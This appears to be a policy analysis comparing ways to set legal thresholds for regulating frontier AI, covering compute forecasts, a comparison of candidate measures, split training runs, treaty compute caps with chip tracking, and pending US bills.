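The number of models above a threshold matters because a regulator needs enough staff to examine them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
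| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts with the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1× a year in the median case. It assumes that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of that year's training compute.

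The size of the largest run is a crucial input. Kumar and Manning assumed that it uses between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Training the models in their data took a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If that total grew 4.1× a year, it would reach about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, and the largest run would use between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is only a rough version of their calculation, but Anthropic's disclosure fits the bottom of the range much better than the top.

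If training runs were smaller, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would probably be lower than forecast, but the number above 10^25 could be higher or lower. Companies that train smaller models could train more of them, since 9 × 10^27 FLOP is enough for nine runs of 10^27 or ninety runs of 10^26. If they instead use the spare compute for experiments and for serving customers, both numbers will fall.

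Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number steady enough that a regulator could plan for the workload.

Such a threshold has two weaknesses. First, the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, and if it overestimates that size fivefold, the threshold will be five times too high. Second, one company's huge run could exempt its rivals from their legal duties. Suppose the largest run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers a rival's model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though that model is no safer than before.

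### Every measure against the same five tests

A legal threshold should be available early, open to outside checks and hard to game. It should also keep its meaning when training methods change, and a court should be able to tell which side of it a model or company is on. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Measure | Known before training | Checkable by outsiders | Stable as methods change | Costly to game | Clear in law |
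|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Effective compute | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pretraining loss | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Inference compute | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Logical depth | No | No | In theory | Unknown | No |
| Energy or power | Yes | Yes, for a whole site | No | Partly | Yes |
| Capability tests | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
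| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |

Developers know a model's total training compute in advance, but governments mostly rely on developers to report it accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check a reported total. Cloud billing records are available now, but they don't cover companies that own their data centres. Software can also recognise training jobs from signs such as network traffic and power use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags will be false alarms if training jobs are rare. For example, if 10 jobs in 1,000 are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs. Nobody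 has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to hide their training runs.

A counter on each chip would measure computation more directly. Nvidia's H100 already has one, but Nvidia designed it for debugging, and the chip's operator may be able to tamper with it. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, that compute would fall by a factor of at least 400 over those 5.5 to 8 years.

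To measure **effective compute**, outsiders have to guess how much a developer's methods multiply its raw compute. Nesov, for example, infers from the published loss curves that Anthropic's newer methods give a multiplier of about 3×. A court could hardly impose a fine based on such an estimate.

A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks pretraining loss is a much better basis than compute for slowing AI, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also support a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. To catch manipulation, they would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal any ability the company had hidden.

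Manipulation of the measured loss would be hard to define in law. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. The company may have good technical reasons for such a change, but the change could also make the measured loss look worse.

A fixed limit could also last for years or only months, depending on which of the two rates found by Cotra and Denain continues.

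The total compute used for inference depends on what users do after a model is released, so it can't determine a developer's duties during training. The speed at which a data centre can run models is easier to limit, and some proposed treaties would do this.

Nobody can calculate logical depth for a trained model, so neither a developer nor a prosecutor could show whether the developer had obeyed a legal limit based on it.

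**Energy or power.** An electricity meter gives a clear number, but it can't establish that a site is training AI. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar to AI training, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Small runs are also hard to notice. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as many commercial buildings use.

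**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what a law about danger is meant to control. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices carry out a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The measure is the difference between the two groups' success rates. But a small trial can give a court only weak evidence. If 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

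Benchmark scores are cheaper to obtain but also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A legal threshold of 155 would fall inside that interval, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it. The interval is as wide as the gain frontier models make in about five months.

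A more basic problem is proving that a model can't do something. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies justify releasing models partly by citing an upper limit on the risk, and that the strongest models are becoming too capable for the tests that used to establish that limit. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Open Philanthropy also warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them.

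**Company revenue or spending** is easy for accountants to check, but lawmakers have trouble choosing the amount. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. The company's 2026 framework uses five times as much. The spending threshold stayed at $1 billion, though the leading companies' budgets have grown greatly.

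### Splitting a run between data centres

Decentralised training means training one model in several data centres at once. This makes the total number of operations harder for anyone except the developer to see, but the legal total stays the same because the developer has to count every operation, wherever it takes place.

If the law required cloud companies to identify any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP, a customer could split a run of that size among four companies, renting 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP from each, and stay below the limit at all of them. The Hyperdimensional essay points out that people who want to avoid such checks can use a published threshold to work out exactly how small to make the pieces.

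Splitting a run is technically difficult, because the data centres have to keep their copies of the model in step. With batches of 16 million tokens, Llama 3.1 405B would need an update about every six seconds on Meta's chips. Sending 405 billion numbers at two bytes each over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 65 seconds, so doing this after every update would make training roughly twelve times slower. If the sites exchanged changes only once every 100 updates, training would take about 11% longer, but their copies would diverge between exchanges and the model might learn less well. Large companies have good reasons to solve this problem anyway, because it is easier to find two gigawatts of power in each of five places than ten in one.

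Regulators could respond by having cloud companies pool their records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A shared register could then add up the four quarters in the example. It would still miss chips the customer owned, and chips rented in a country outside the scheme.

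### Limits in proposed treaties

Most domestic thresholds trigger paperwork and tests. Several proposed treaties would instead use a threshold as a ceiling. Mistakes in setting a ceiling are more serious, because one set too low blocks harmless work and one set too high permits what the treaty is meant to prevent.

Proposed thresholds differ widely. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. A draft treaty from MIRI that year would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

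A limit on computing speed can help enforce a limit on total computation. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a lone owner of an unmonitored cluster that size would struggle to break a ban set at that total. A hundred such clusters working together could reach it in under three weeks.

Aguirre's speed limit is much looser. If OpenAI's model had a trillion active parameters, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used an average of about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s to write text, less than 1% of the limit. Even if they read ten times as much as they wrote, they would have stayed below 10% of the limit.

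Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals to see which parts would fail first as dangerous training took less compute. They divide enforcement into three tasks: watching known data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two would remain possible at lower thresholds. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a known data centre or, as a last resort, cut the site's power. New chips can be tracked because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical at lower thresholds, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

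Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of maximum speed, a site of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months, 10^25 in a month and 10^24 in three days. A treaty could therefore rely on satellites to some extent if its ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, but not if it were 10^24.

Records of who bought chips help close the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Ten thousand hidden chips would be only 0.3% of that last group. If a treaty tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began, which is a reason to start tracking early.

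The disclosure about Claude makes this more urgent. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms while monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, a secret project needs fewer chips, and a pause can't last as long. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot of compute. Nesov guesses that a developer with the newest methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. But if methods become 3× more efficient each year, matching Fable 5 would take about 10^25 FLOP two years later.

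### Combining two tests

No measure passes all five tests, but combining two can work better than using one alone. The simplest combination, which Heim and Koessler recommend, is to filter models by compute and then test their capabilities. Judging by the recent Claude models, the filter should probably be nearer 10^25 than 10^26 floating-point operations.

Another option is to combine compute with a test of the company's size. It matters a great deal whether the law joins the two with "and" or "or". These four invented companies show the difference, using Anthropic's thresholds:

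| Company | Largest model | AI revenue and research spending | Covered if both tests apply | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Billions of dollars | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Large firm with many small models | 10^24 FLOP | Billions of dollars | No | Yes |
| Small firm copying a rival's model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $20 million | No | No |

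Anthropic's framework requires both. According to Huxiu, only five companies currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This exempts start-ups, even one with a frontier model. Neither version covers the small firm in the last row, however capable its model is.

The investor David Sacks thinks even this approach would cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as asking whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier and predicting that the draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models is even roughly correct, Sacks is right that the compute test will soon exclude few serious developers. But if the bill keeps the framework's financial test, it would cover only firms that also have $500 million in revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

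### Bills before Congress

A law can use one trigger to decide whom it covers and a much stricter one to decide when the government may step in, as Anthropic's draft bill does. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Huxiu adds that the risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. No publicly known AI incident would have met these conditions. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, according to Huxiu.

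Safety advocates objected that these conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Compute is little help with this second trigger. To show that harm is imminent, the government would need evidence of what the model can do and who might misuse it, probably before anything had gone wrong.

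According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the White House was close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing models before release in July 2026, but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model.

In early December, Transformer described three major proposals from members of Congress that would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their powers differ, so they call for different measures. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Developers would need to know well in advance whether they had to apply, so a test based on compute or company would work better for deciding which models are covered, while capability tests would inform the approval decision. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal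 safety standards, so a broad filter that catches some harmless models would do less damage than under the MONITOR Act.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither compute nor company size can measure that growth, so a regulator would need something like a capability index. If the government allowed a company to gain 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, about half the recent rate, a score as uncertain as Gemini 3 Pro's would have an uncertainty range nearly as wide as the whole year's allowance.
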